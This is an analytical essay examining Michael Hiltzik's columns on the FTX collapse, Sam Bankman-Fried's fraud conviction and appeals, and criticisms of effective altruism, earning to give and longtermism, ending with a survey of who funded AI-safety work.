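# Michael Hiltzik on effective altruism, longtermism and Sam Bankman-Fried

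## Who is Michael Hiltzik, and what did he report about Sam Bankman-Fried?

Michael Hiltzik is an American journalist who writes a business and economics column for the Los Angeles Times. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and within days its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went from celebrated young billionaire to target of a federal investigation. Hiltzik wrote several columns about the affair, including one arguing that the collapse had exposed a weakness in effective altruism, the charitable movement Bankman-Fried claimed to follow. In October 2026 he criticized the belief, held by many in that movement, that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity.

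Hiltzik was born in New York in 1952. He joined the Los Angeles Times as a financial writer in 1981 and later reported for it from Nairobi and Moscow. In 1999 he and his colleague Chuck Philips won a Pulitzer Prize for a series on corruption in the music business. Part of the series covered a charity, run by the organisation behind the Grammy awards, that passed on very little of the money it raised. His books include histories of Xerox's computer laboratory in Palo Alto, of the physicist Ernest Lawrence and of the American railroad barons. His columns on effective altruism are short, and he came to the subject as a business reporter, through the bankruptcy of Bankman-Fried's company FTX.

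### Effective altruism and the road to FTX

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. For example, an effective altruist who wanted to help blind people would pay for eye operations that save the sight of many people in poor countries, rather than spend the same money training one guide dog in a rich country.

Earning to give means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. A programmer who would like to work for a malaria charity might instead work at an investment bank and give the charity enough each year to employ two people.

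Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Longtermists think preventing a pandemic that could kill everyone matters far more than saving the people now alive, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Many effective altruists are not longtermists and give mainly to global health or animal welfare.

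William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at Oxford who helped to found the movement, had lunch with Bankman-Fried in 2012 and made the case for earning to give. Bankman-Fried was then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He cared a great deal about the suffering of farm animals and was thinking of working for an animal-welfare group. MacAskill's argument, which he has also made in print, is that a charity that loses a good applicant hires the next best one, so the applicant's own contribution is only the difference between the two. A trading firm would also find a replacement, but that person would probably keep the salary rather than donate it. Someone with a gift for mathematics may therefore do more for animals by becoming a trader and paying for staff the charities could not otherwise afford.

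Bankman-Fried took the advice. According to the UNC School of Government's *Book Review* of *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's 2023 book about him, the movement encouraged him to make as much money as possible. He went to the Wall Street trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half of his pay. In 2017 he and several colleagues set up a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, and in 2019 he launched FTX, which became one of the world's largest exchanges.

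By September 2022, Forbes put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $17.2 billion. He had told a House committee in May that he had promised to donate 99% of his wealth to charity. He had already begun giving some of it away through the FTX Future Fund, which he and his colleagues financed to make grants to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

### The collapse and the criminal case

Customers of the FTX exchange deposited dollars or crypto tokens and traded them with one another, and FTX told them that the deposits remained their own. Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda, a separate company that traded for its own profit. Customers' money reached Alameda in two ways. In its early years FTX had trouble getting a bank account, so customers wired their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent them. Alameda could also withdraw customers' deposits through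 the exchange's software. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified that on Bankman-Fried's instructions he had allowed Alameda's balance to fall below zero, eventually by as much as $65 billion, which no other customer could do. When another trader's balance ran too low, the system sold off that trader's positions, but Alameda could keep withdrawing other people's deposits.

FTX collapsed in nine days. On 2 November 2022 a leaked balance sheet showed that Alameda depended on tokens that nobody wanted to buy, according to Air Mail. A good part of these were FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued. On 6 November the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that his company would sell its own FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and on 8 November it stopped paying them. On 10 November the Future Fund's team and MacAskill, who had advised the fund, resigned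 and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive.

Police in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, arrested Bankman-Fried in December. After his extradition he was released to his parents' house in Palo Alto on a $250 million bond, according to Fortune (2022). Wang and two other senior colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him. On 2 November 2023 a jury in New York convicted him on all seven counts. AllSides' *Bankman-Fried Appeals Fraud Conviction and 25-Year Sentence* (2024) lists five of them: wire fraud against FTX's customers, wire fraud against Alameda's lenders, conspiracy to commit each, and conspiracy to defraud FTX's investors. The other two were conspiracy to commit commodities fraud and conspiracy to launder money.

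Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024 to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, and refused to give him credit for whatever the bankruptcy might recover (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, Associated Press).

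That last point has been central to the case ever since. Bankman-Fried maintains that FTX always had more assets than debts and merely ran short of cash when customers all wanted their money at once. Some of its investments did turn out very well. Molly White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, singles out a stake in the AI company Anthropic, which did much to fund the repayment of customers. But on 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the conviction, holding that a later rise in the value of the assets had no bearing on whether he had committed fraud. White traces part of the judges' reasoning to *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision under which a person who lies to get someone's money commits fraud even without meaning to leave the victim poorer. Judge Barrington Parker applied this principle to FTX, writing that the customers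 "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money to Alameda" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*), so it made no difference how firmly he expected to return it.

On 10 September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take his case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, the petition raises the questions of whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether the $11 billion forfeiture is constitutional. In June, *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon* (Grinstein, 2026) reported that he had also applied for a presidential pardon. White notes that the application, oddly, is for a pardon after completion of sentence, which would restore rights such as the vote but would not let him out early. President Trump has in the past sounded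 reluctant to pardon him at all. Neither the Court nor the president appears to have acted by early December 2026.

### Hiltzik's columns on Bankman-Fried

Three days after the bankruptcy filing, the financial press was reporting that Bankman-Fried's $16 billion fortune had vanished in less than a week. Hiltzik (2022), in *Crypto tycoon Sam Bankman-Fried didn’t lose a $16-billion fortune*, replied that the money had never existed. He reasoned that Bankman-Fried either had $16 billion at the start of the week and still had a good share of it, or had close to nothing at both times, and he favored the second explanation.

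His evidence was a balance sheet that the Financial Times had published. FTX had about $900 million in assets it could sell quickly, against nearly $9 billion in liabilities. Its other assets included $554 million in FTT and $2.2 billion in Serum, another token FTX had created. The Forbes and Bloomberg estimates were both based on a single round of investment in January 2022, when venture investors put in $420 million at a price that implied a huge value for the whole company.

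Hiltzik explained the trick in that arithmetic with the older case of Theranos, a fraudulent blood-testing company. Investors had paid $400 million for 4.4% of it, which implied that the whole company was worth about $9 billion. Forbes therefore credited its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, who owned half, with $4.5 billion. But if the next investors had demanded half the company for their $400 million, the whole would have been worth $800 million. Hiltzik added that Bankman-Fried's promise to give away 99% of his wealth was easy to make because he had none.

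The either-or is too strict. Paper fortunes can disappear in days, as Hiltzik's own figures show. FTX valued its Serum tokens at $5.4 billion only a week before it listed them at $2.2 billion. Some of the assets on its books also had real value, as the Anthropic stake later proved. But nobody could have sold those tokens for anything like the stated sums, and journalists had repeated a valuation without asking what it was based on. The courts have since given another reason to doubt that the fortune was ever Bankman-Fried's. By their account, he bought investments with his customers' money, so even the good ones were hardly his to give away.

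In another column from the same month, Hiltzik argued that the collapse discredited cryptocurrency as a whole. According to the headline, the implosion of one billionaire showed "that the whole field is built on quicksand". Hiltzik wrote that Bankman-Fried had wanted to make crypto look legitimate but had only added to the evidence against trusting it. He gave some of his reasons in the column about the missing fortune. Unlike bonds, he argued, cryptocurrencies produce no income, so their prices can settle anywhere. He added that nobody had explained what they are good for, apart from paying ransoms to hackers, and that Bankman-Fried himself had conceded that talk of their usefulness involved "a lot of hand-waving". Later that year, Hiltzik was the guest on a Los Angeles Times (2022) podcast about the crash in crypto prices and whether regulated crypto would still be crypto.

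One exchange's bankruptcy is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. FTX collapsed because of the stealing of customers' deposits, an old crime that doesn't require a blockchain. Hiltzik half concedes this when he points out that ordinary brokerages must keep clients' assets separate from their own. Lawmakers could extend that rule to crypto. His argument is stronger on problems specific to crypto. A conventional broker cannot easily invent a currency, set its price and count it among its reserves, as FTX did with two currencies. Bitcoin has since recovered, passing $100,000 in December 2024, but a sceptic who thinks its price can settle anywhere won't be refuted by a high one.

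Hiltzik's column on the missing fortune left open whether Bankman-Fried had fooled himself or knew that he was living a lie. Lewis's *Going Infinite*, published in October 2023 just as the trial was starting, leans towards self-deception and stops short of accusing him of calculated fraud. Lewis, the author of *Moneyball*, had met Bankman-Fried in 2021 through a friend who was thinking of going into business with him, according to the London Review of Books, and had then spent hundreds of hours with him, up to the last days before the arrest.

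Some reviewers thought Bankman-Fried had deceived Lewis. Fortune (2023) headlined its review with the claim that Lewis's own protagonist had fooled him. Roberts (2023), who had called Lewis one of his literary heroes, repeated the verdict that Lewis had become Bankman-Fried's "last and most willing victim". Before the jury reached its decision, White observed that the book largely supported Bankman-Fried's claims and that Lewis was staking his reputation on them. She thought a conviction would put the book in an awkward position.

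Lewis's answer, quoted in American Banker's *Book review*, was that the "very easy, lazy thing to do right now" would be to make Bankman-Fried look as bad as possible. Lewis had observed him closely and thought the picture of him as a calculating swindler was wrong. In a television interview at the time, he also said that FTX had not been a Ponzi scheme and that its underlying business was sound. In August 2024, after the verdict, he still argued that Bankman-Fried lacked the "character of a thief".

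Lewis may be right about Bankman-Fried's character. He knew him far better than most critics did, and a person can take other people's money while sincerely expecting to put it back. But the appeals court has ruled that such an expectation is no defence. The evidence also strongly indicated that Bankman-Fried lied to customers while he spent their deposits, which was the question the jury had to decide.

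## What does Hiltzik say the FTX collapse shows about effective altruism?

After writing about Bankman-Fried's missing fortune, Hiltzik turned to effective altruism later in November 2022. *How Sam Bankman-Fried exploited the 'effective altruism' fad to get rich* (2022) argues that FTX and the movement had needed each other, and that Bankman-Fried's money had blinded the movement's leaders to the faults of cryptocurrency. Hiltzik thought those leaders revealed that the movement was empty at its core when they had to explain that giving to charity does not justify fraud. These arguments depend on what happened at FTX, but the rest of his case would apply to any very rich donor. He argued that philanthropists have long used gifts to clean up their reputations, that few great fortunes are morally neutral, and that the rich should not set public priorities according to their private tastes.

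### Earning to give and its limits

Hiltzik begins with the lunch at which MacAskill made the case for earning to give, a story he says dazzled interviewers. The journalist Adam Fisher had retold it two months earlier in *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (2022), a profile on the website of Sequoia Capital, which had invested in FTX. Hiltzik describes effective altruism as the philosophy by which Bankman-Fried "guided his way" to a supposed fortune, and calls it a rationalization for wealth. That description fits earning to give better than the movement as a whole, which also asks people on ordinary salaries to donate.

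MacAskill did strongly promote the idea of earning more in order to give more. Malik (2023), in *Ineffective Altruism*, quotes him as arguing that people who earn as much as they can and donate it well "can each save hundreds of lives", which would make finance an ethical career. But Malik also reports that MacAskill says he lives on £26,000 a year and gives away the rest, and anyone who follows that example has very little wealth left to rationalize.

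80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded, was more cautious about earning to give than Hiltzik's account suggests. In July 2015 it published a post arguing that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. In *Universalisability*, it called earning to give one option it wanted to put "on the map", and added that many people suited to high earning could do better elsewhere.

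It also set limits on how to earn the money. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in June 2017, advises against seriously harmful careers in "the vast majority of cases", even where the benefits seem greater than the harm. It tells readers to avoid doing anything in a job that common sense finds very wrong. In the article, Todd and MacAskill (2017) ask whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the people affected consent, and whether anyone exploits them. They conclude that some jobs in finance are impermissible and that others might be justified. Spending customers' deposits without their knowledge fails the test of consent.

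MacAskill's case for working in finance rests partly on the idea that somebody else would take the job anyway. A drug dealer could make the same argument and add that he gives more to charity than his rivals would. The 2017 article rules out that conclusion, but it leaves each earner to judge how harmful his own business is, and people tend to underestimate harm they profit from.

### What FTX and the movement gave each other

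Bankman-Fried could hardly have started without the movement. According to The Washington Post, the first people he hired for Alameda were effective altruists, and its first $50 million came through a connection in the movement. In *EA, FTX, and SBF*, the economist Paul Romer quotes the Sequoia profile: "All the employees, all the funding—everything was EA to start with." Romer presumes the profile was meant to reassure potential investors when FTX was desperate for cash, so its favorable claims deserve some caution, including the claim that half of Alameda's profits went for a time to charities linked to the movement.

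Once FTX was raising hundreds of millions of dollars from venture investors, it no longer relied on effective altruists for capital, but they had begun to rely on Bankman-Fried. Puck's *The Bankman-Fried Mystique* credits him with doing more than anyone else to bring the movement into the mainstream, and Mounk, in *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, writes that most of its core institutions had come to depend on his philanthropy. But Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was a larger donor. He had given more than $440 million through Open Philanthropy, while Timothy Noah, in The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*, puts the Future Fund's pledges at $160 million. Hiltzik is right that each side gained a great deal from the other, but the movement would have existed without FTX.

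Hiltzik also charges that "the siren call of Bankman-Fried's wealth blinded MacAskill and his colleagues" to the emptiness of cryptocurrency, a field full of fraud that nobody had shown to be useful. Some people in and around the movement did see trouble. In August 2022 the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer complained to The New Yorker that Bankman-Fried had too much influence. Noah recounts that she mocked the assumption that "he's good at crypto so he must be good at public policy". Lewis's book describes how about half of Alameda's early staff, many of them effective altruists, quit in 2018 after losing trust in how Bankman-Fried ran the firm.

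MacAskill could not have learned from any of this that Alameda was going to spend customers' deposits, and FTX's professional investors missed it too. But Hiltzik's complaint is about crypto itself, and anyone could have asked in 2021 what crypto was good for. A defender of MacAskill might answer that a trader who wins money from speculators and spends it on malaria nets does some good even if the trading is pointless.

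That answer fails if the business does real damage. Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, argues in *(Re-)Assessing Effective Altruism and Earning to Give After Sam Bankman-Fried* that it did. Bitcoin mining uses enormous amounts of energy, so even an honest and successful FTX would have harmed the climate by increasing demand for the currency. Effective altruists seem to have expected much less evidence from Bankman-Fried's industry before taking his money than they expect from a charity before giving to it, and to that extent Hiltzik's charge holds.

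### The empty core

Within days of the bankruptcy filing, MacAskill posted a statement on the website of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he had co-founded. If FTX's executives had lied to or defrauded customers, he wrote, they "were not acting in accordance with the principles of effective altruism". He added that the movement was not about a single individual. Hiltzik thought that people who have to spell this out must have a hollow philosophy.

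That inference is too quick. The movement's most famous donor had been accused of fraud, and the leaders of almost any organisation would have stated the obvious in that position. MacAskill also didn't invent the principle for the occasion, since the article on harmful jobs was already five years old.

Hiltzik's point is better if he means that the ban on fraud doesn't follow easily from the aim of doing the most good. Dorf explains why by imagining a Robin Hood who is good at making balloon animals and cracking safes. He could volunteer as a clown at a children's hospital, or he could rob banks of millions and give most of it to effective charities. Someone who simply adds up the good and subtracts the harm should tell him to rob banks, because deposit insurance would spread the loss so thinly that each depositor in a rich country would barely notice, while the money would do a great deal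 for people in poor ones.

This is act-utilitarian reasoning, which judges each action by its effect on everyone's well-being. Many utilitarians avoid the conclusion by judging general rules instead. They argue that a firm rule against theft does more good than letting people decide for themselves when stealing is worthwhile. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that its limits make sense even for someone who cares only about consequences. It also gives some weight to the common-sense view that ends don't always justify means.

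So Hiltzik's central criticism has some merit. Effective altruists can explain why people shouldn't steal to do good, as Robin Hood did, but their explanation allows exceptions, and someone very confident in his own calculations may decide that his case is one of them.

### Believer or impostor

Many defenders replied that one fraudster cannot discredit a movement. Raw Story's *Sam Bankman-Fried is not an effective altruist* calls it unfortunate that so many people were discovering a promising charitable movement through the FTX scandal. Dorf, who isn't a utilitarian, defended earning to give on similar grounds in December 2022. If Bankman-Fried meant well and made bad decisions, he argued, then he was just poor at earning, and other people could do it better. If he was a swindler from the start, he discredited only himself, just as a man who collects money for a children's hospital and buys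 a beach house with it doesn't discredit children's hospitals.

After the conviction, Dorf wrote a column for the legal website Verdict, *Maybe Sam Bankman-Fried Is an Altruist and a Crook* (2023), about a possibility he had left out before. Bankman-Fried may have stolen because he meant well. On this view, Dorf wrote, the lying and stealing "were a feature" and "the only bug was getting caught". Someone who believes that humanity's survival for millions of years could depend on the profits of his trading fund won't worry much about the deposits of crypto speculators.

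In a companion post, *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism* (2023), Dorf stood by his earlier conclusion because a certain kind of utilitarian could still hope that the next person to try earning to give would succeed. That is little comfort to the movement. The comparison with the children's hospital holds only if Bankman-Fried was an impostor, and if he was sincere, his beliefs may be partly to blame.

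The best-known evidence about Bankman-Fried's sincerity comes from Twitter messages he exchanged with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who shares many of the movement's values, less than a week after the bankruptcy. A few months earlier, Piper had asked him about a comparison between founding a crypto company and founding a tobacco company, and whether there was a line he wouldn't cross even for a good cause. According to ChainCatcher's translation of her article, he said there had to be one, because otherwise the harm could far outweigh the good.

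Piper now asked whether that had been a public-relations answer, and Bankman-Fried told her it was "not true, not really". In the exchange White reproduces in *The FTX trial, day eleven*, Piper then asked whether "the ethics stuff" was "mostly a front", and whether people simply like winners and hate losers. "Yeah," he replied, adding that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot".

Many readers took this as a confession that he had never been an altruist. Al-Sibai read it roughly that way in *Sam Bankman-Fried Admits the "Ethics Stuff" Was "Mostly a Front"*. But *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a post on the movement's forum, pointed out that he and Piper had been discussing moral limits. On that reading, he was admitting that he had only pretended to accept limits on what he would do to achieve good, which would support Dorf's account of him. Another of his remarks fits the first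 reading. He told Piper that he had needed to be good at talking about ethics because of "this dumb game we woke westerners play", in which people say the right things so that everyone will like them.

It's also unclear how far to believe Bankman-Fried. When prosecutors offered the messages as evidence, they argued that he had probably been truthful because he thought he was talking privately to someone he trusted. Piper's account weakens that argument, because she denied that they were friends and was sure he knew she was a reporter writing about him. In another issue of her newsletter, White warned readers to treat all his interviews from those weeks as attempts to avoid prison. But telling a journalist that his ethics were a front seems unlikely to have helped him do that.

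Bankman-Fried's conduct before he was rich is better evidence. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism* summarizes Lewis's account, in which he had held utilitarian views since childhood. He was a vegan who campaigned against factory farming, and he began donating from his Jane Street pay years before he had FTX to promote.

The evidence from Bankman-Fried's later life is mixed. Mounk accuses him of spending enormous sums on a lavish lifestyle, but Lewis found him indifferent to the luxuries of the Bahamas compound and usually at his desk. At the trial, an accounting professor traced the $16.4 million spent on a house for Bankman-Fried's parents to investors' money.

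The most direct testimony came from Caroline Ellison, Bankman-Fried's former girlfriend, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty. She told the jury that he considered himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" held up. Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, but her account fits both his early life and the narrower reading of the messages to Piper. It is therefore more plausible that Bankman-Fried was the sincere crook Dorf describes than that he made up his altruism to attract customers.

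Hiltzik's headline creates a problem for his argument by describing Bankman-Fried as exploiting effective altruism. If Bankman-Fried only pretended to believe in it, the movement was partly his victim, and a philosophy he didn't hold can't have led him to steal. But Hiltzik also calls the philosophy a rationalization for wealth, and people generally believe their own rationalizations, at least in part.

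The two charges are compatible if Bankman-Fried was a believer who also enjoyed what his beliefs did for his reputation. Members of the movement reached the same point in their own debate. *Was SBF a naive utilitarian* (2022), a forum post, asked readers to choose between a utilitarian who went too far and a "sociopath" laundering his reputation, but the question was withdrawn after someone pointed out that he could be both. Hiltzik's concession that the movement's promoters are sincere also helps his case, because someone else can use what they sincerely teach as an excuse. But Hiltzik cannot treat the fraud as proof against the philosophy without first showing that Bankman-Fried took it seriously.

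Even then, belief is only part of the explanation. Most people who earn to give don't steal, and Alex Mashinsky, whose crypto lending company Celsius went bankrupt in the same year as FTX, pleaded guilty to fraud without any such philosophy.

Still, some of the movement's friends accepted a share of the blame. Dylan Matthews of Vox wrote in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) that "profound philosophical errors" had enabled the collapse. *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to...*, a forum post about the crime, called on the movement to find out what part it had played, for reasons of integrity rather than publicity. The movement has not cut every tie with FTX, either. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (November 2026) reported that Manifund, which raises money for the movement's projects, had hired Ellison as an administrator,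 causing considerable uproar.

### Objections that don't need FTX

Hiltzik places Bankman-Fried in a line of tycoons who used philanthropy to improve their reputations, among them Andrew Carnegie, Henry Ford and John D. Rockefeller. He is right about the history. Carnegie's company fought a bloody battle with striking steelworkers at Homestead in 1892, but most people now know him for the libraries and concert hall he funded.

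But Carnegie gave away money from a business he owned. Bankman-Fried was giving while he was still building his company, and trial evidence traced some of his circle's political donations to FTX customers' money. His generosity helped him win trust that he was already abusing, which is worse than giving to improve a reputation afterwards.

Others have made the charge more harshly. *The Effective Altruism Fig Leaf Never Truly Covered the Shame Underneath* (2022), by a colleague of Dorf's, says the movement's reasoning about the far future was "all but designed" to clean up billionaires' loot. Scharpf (2026) was still making the charge in December 2026, in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*. Hiltzik's concession about sincerity makes his version milder and easier to defend.

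The gifts may still do good. A library lends books however its founder treated his workers, and Matthews maintained that the causes Bankman-Fried had promised to fund were as worthwhile after the collapse as before it. The objection is a better reason to be slow to admire donors than it is for a charity to turn down honest money.

Hiltzik also argues that people seldom make great fortunes without doing harm, and gives Jeff Bezos of Amazon as an example. Dorf also uses Bezos, to show a problem with earning to give. If better conditions in Amazon's warehouses would benefit workers, but would reduce what Bezos eventually gives away by more than that benefit, then someone who strictly applies the logic of earning to give should side with Amazon against its workers.

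Dorf concludes that earning to give is defensible in principle if the business is ethical. He suspects that ethical people are a minority among those who want to become billionaires, and that the laws that let them amass giant fortunes probably do more harm than good. He offers no figures for either claim. The objection also applies to few of the people who earn to give. A programmer who donates half her salary, for example, is not amassing a giant fortune.

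Hiltzik quotes Noah, who thinks effective altruists avoid any subject likely to offend billionaires. Noah searched the movement's online forum and found five posts on economic inequality, compared with 39 on blockchain technology and 205 on wild animal welfare. He also pointed out that Bankman-Fried, who gave Democrats about $37 million for the 2022 elections, had warned against their proposed tax on billionaires.

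Counting posts is a crude test. The largest economic gaps are between countries, and effective altruists who pay for malaria nets or give cash to poor families are addressing those gaps, even if they classify the subject as global health. But Noah is right that such giving doesn't challenge the donor's own position. A movement that depends on two billionaires has an obvious reason not to ask whether billionaires should exist. Noah admits that other philanthropies avoid the subject just as much.

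Hiltzik's remaining objection is to rich people who set public priorities by private taste. "Taste" is an odd word to use against effective altruism in particular, because effective altruists want a donor who follows his taste by giving a wing to his favourite museum to look at the evidence and pay for something that saves lives instead.

The objection is stronger if it is about power. Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, warn that the movement could end up as a "playground for wealthy donors". Even if the research is careful, a donor decides which questions to study and whose answers to act on, and nobody can vote him out. Taxing the money would give those choices to elected governments, as Hiltzik's argument suggests. But governments answer to their own voters, who don't include farm animals or children with malaria in other countries, so a more democratic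 system might well do less for those Bankman-Fried first set out to help.

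## Does the money behind AI-risk work bear out his criticism of longtermism?

Hiltzik has written very little about longtermism. His November 2022 column on effective altruism mentioned the long-term aims of the FTX Future Fund and giving meant to benefit humanity "into the limitless future", but he does not appear to have connected this with AI or explained where longtermists go wrong. He does not seem to have returned to the subject since. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (October 2026), he dismissed predictions that AI will kill everyone and complained that they distract from job losses and the environmental damage done by data centers. Someone could accept this criticism of forecasts and still think that future generations matter enormously.

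Hiltzik did not link the fear of AI to longtermism, but other critics did. Parmy Olson (2023), a Bloomberg columnist, wrote that the fear of extinction by AI had caught on partly because of Silicon Valley's fixation on longtermism. A report in the Taipei Times (2023) described critics who thought the obsession with extinction drew attention away from data theft and biased algorithms. Hiltzik makes a similar complaint about distraction, but he blames bad forecasting rather than a philosophy. He did explicitly object to rich donors, and the funding of AI-risk work is a good test of that objection.

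### From future lives to AI

Longtermists worry most about existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Many think AI poses the largest such risk, so they fund AI safety work, meaning research and policy efforts to prevent harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. They reason that even a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal if a very large number of future lives are at stake.

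Suppose a donor has $1 billion to give. If malaria nets save one life for every $5,000, the money would save 200,000 people. The donor could instead spend it on AI safety and, say, lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, that is worth 8,000 lives on average, so the nets would save far more people. But if humanity would otherwise survive for another 100,000 years, with ten billion births each century, ten trillion people are yet to be born. A one-in-a-million chance of saving all of them is worth ten million lives, fifty times as many as the nets would save.

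Some longtermists use much bigger numbers. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that 10<sup>23</sup> people could exist if humanity colonized the galaxies around our own. With a future that large, the donor should prefer AI safety even if the money lowered the risk by only three chances in a billion billion. The article also quotes MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves, who wrote that a first assessment of an action can often ignore its effects over the next hundred, or even thousand, years. Someone who followed that advice would give almost no weight to relieving extreme poverty for its own sake.

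The main objection is that the probabilities are guesses. If the donor's $1 billion lowers the risk by one in a billion, it is worth 10,000 lives on the ten-trillion figure, and the nets would save twenty times as many. Nobody knows how to tell the two cases apart. The gift could also raise the risk, if the research helps companies build more powerful systems sooner, and then all those future lives count against it. Jacobin argues that safety research has had this side effect. In reinforcement learning with human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings. This has not solved the problem of aligning AI with human aims, but it has greatly improved the products.

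Longtermists reply that donors can't avoid guessing at the probabilities. Someone who gives the whole $1 billion to malaria nets because they save more lives is assuming that AI safety work would lower the risk by less than one in fifty million. Governments also have to decide how high to build flood defences without knowing how bad the worst flood will be. And longtermists don't need to count people in other galaxies, as Bostrom does, because the calculation favors AI safety work even with much smaller numbers. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the probabilities are uncertain. It's less convincing on whether the money does good or harm, because AI safety funding could increase the risk it is meant to reduce, whereas flood engineers know that a higher wall won't bring more rain.

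The case for AI safety can also rest only on the lives of people alive today. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, estimated in 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to Hiltzik. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent to 800 million deaths on average. The donor's $1 billion would then save as many lives on average as the malaria nets if it removed one four-thousandth of the risk.

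How much the case for AI-risk spending relies on longtermism therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Olson wrote in 2023 that computer scientists tended to see only a tiny chance of extinction. If they are right, a donor has to count future generations to justify the spending. If Hubinger's estimate is even roughly right, concern for one's own children is enough. His figure is also a guess, so the objection about probabilities applies to both arguments, but showing that we owe nothing to people in the distant future refutes only the longtermist one.

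### Where the money went

The FTX Future Fund was openly longtermist. In February 2022, its team wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund* that they planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend $1 billion. They named the safe development of AI first among their interests. By June they had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* estimates that about $32 million of this, roughly a quarter, went to AI safety research.

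Much of this was ordinary academic and educational spending. *FTX grants*, a copy of the fund's grant list, includes $490,000 for a nine-week summer program in which up to 100 students would study machine learning and its safety, and $35,000 for a policy retreat on governing AI. Both were "regrants", chosen by people outside the fund. But the fund, which MacAskill was advising, also gave a good deal to the movement itself. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary counted $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill also advised, and about $7 million for fellowships and prizes at these and other organisations with links to him. The total, about $36 million, is a little more than the estimate for AI safety.

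After the bankruptcy, many recipients had to give the money back. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to its announcement in *EV updates*. The forum post *FTX examiner report* quotes the bankruptcy examiner's finding that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. The estate judged the smallest donations not worth the cost of pursuing. The two-year deadline for further claims against recipients passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*, by a forum writer called Molly.

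Bankman-Fried's largest bet on AI was a $500 million investment in Anthropic, which Lawfare recounts he made with his customers' money. That was about fifteen times what his fund seems to have spent on AI safety grants. Anthropic says it wants to make AI safe, but it also builds and sells some of the world's most powerful AI systems.

Open Philanthropy, the larger funder, faced the same ambiguity. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance it, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. It aimed to influence how OpenAI handled safety. OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT and set off a commercial race to build more capable AI, so it is hard to say whether the grant made the world safer. Open Philanthropy's announcement also disclosed that Karnofsky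 was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic.

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism movement since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). AI has become its largest concern. Jacobin calculates that in 2025 nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in grants went to "long-term and existential risk", most of it for AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. But in July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds charities such as those that hand out malaria nets, to $1 billion.

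Anthropic's founders and staff could soon give away far more than that. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. In *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Fortune went through the resulting promises, which fall into two groups:

| Promise | Value | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledged shares, and the company's match for those pledges | about $136 billion at $83 a share | Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into the fund but has given no timetable for spending them. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. |
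| The seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their own shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding, with no recipients decided |

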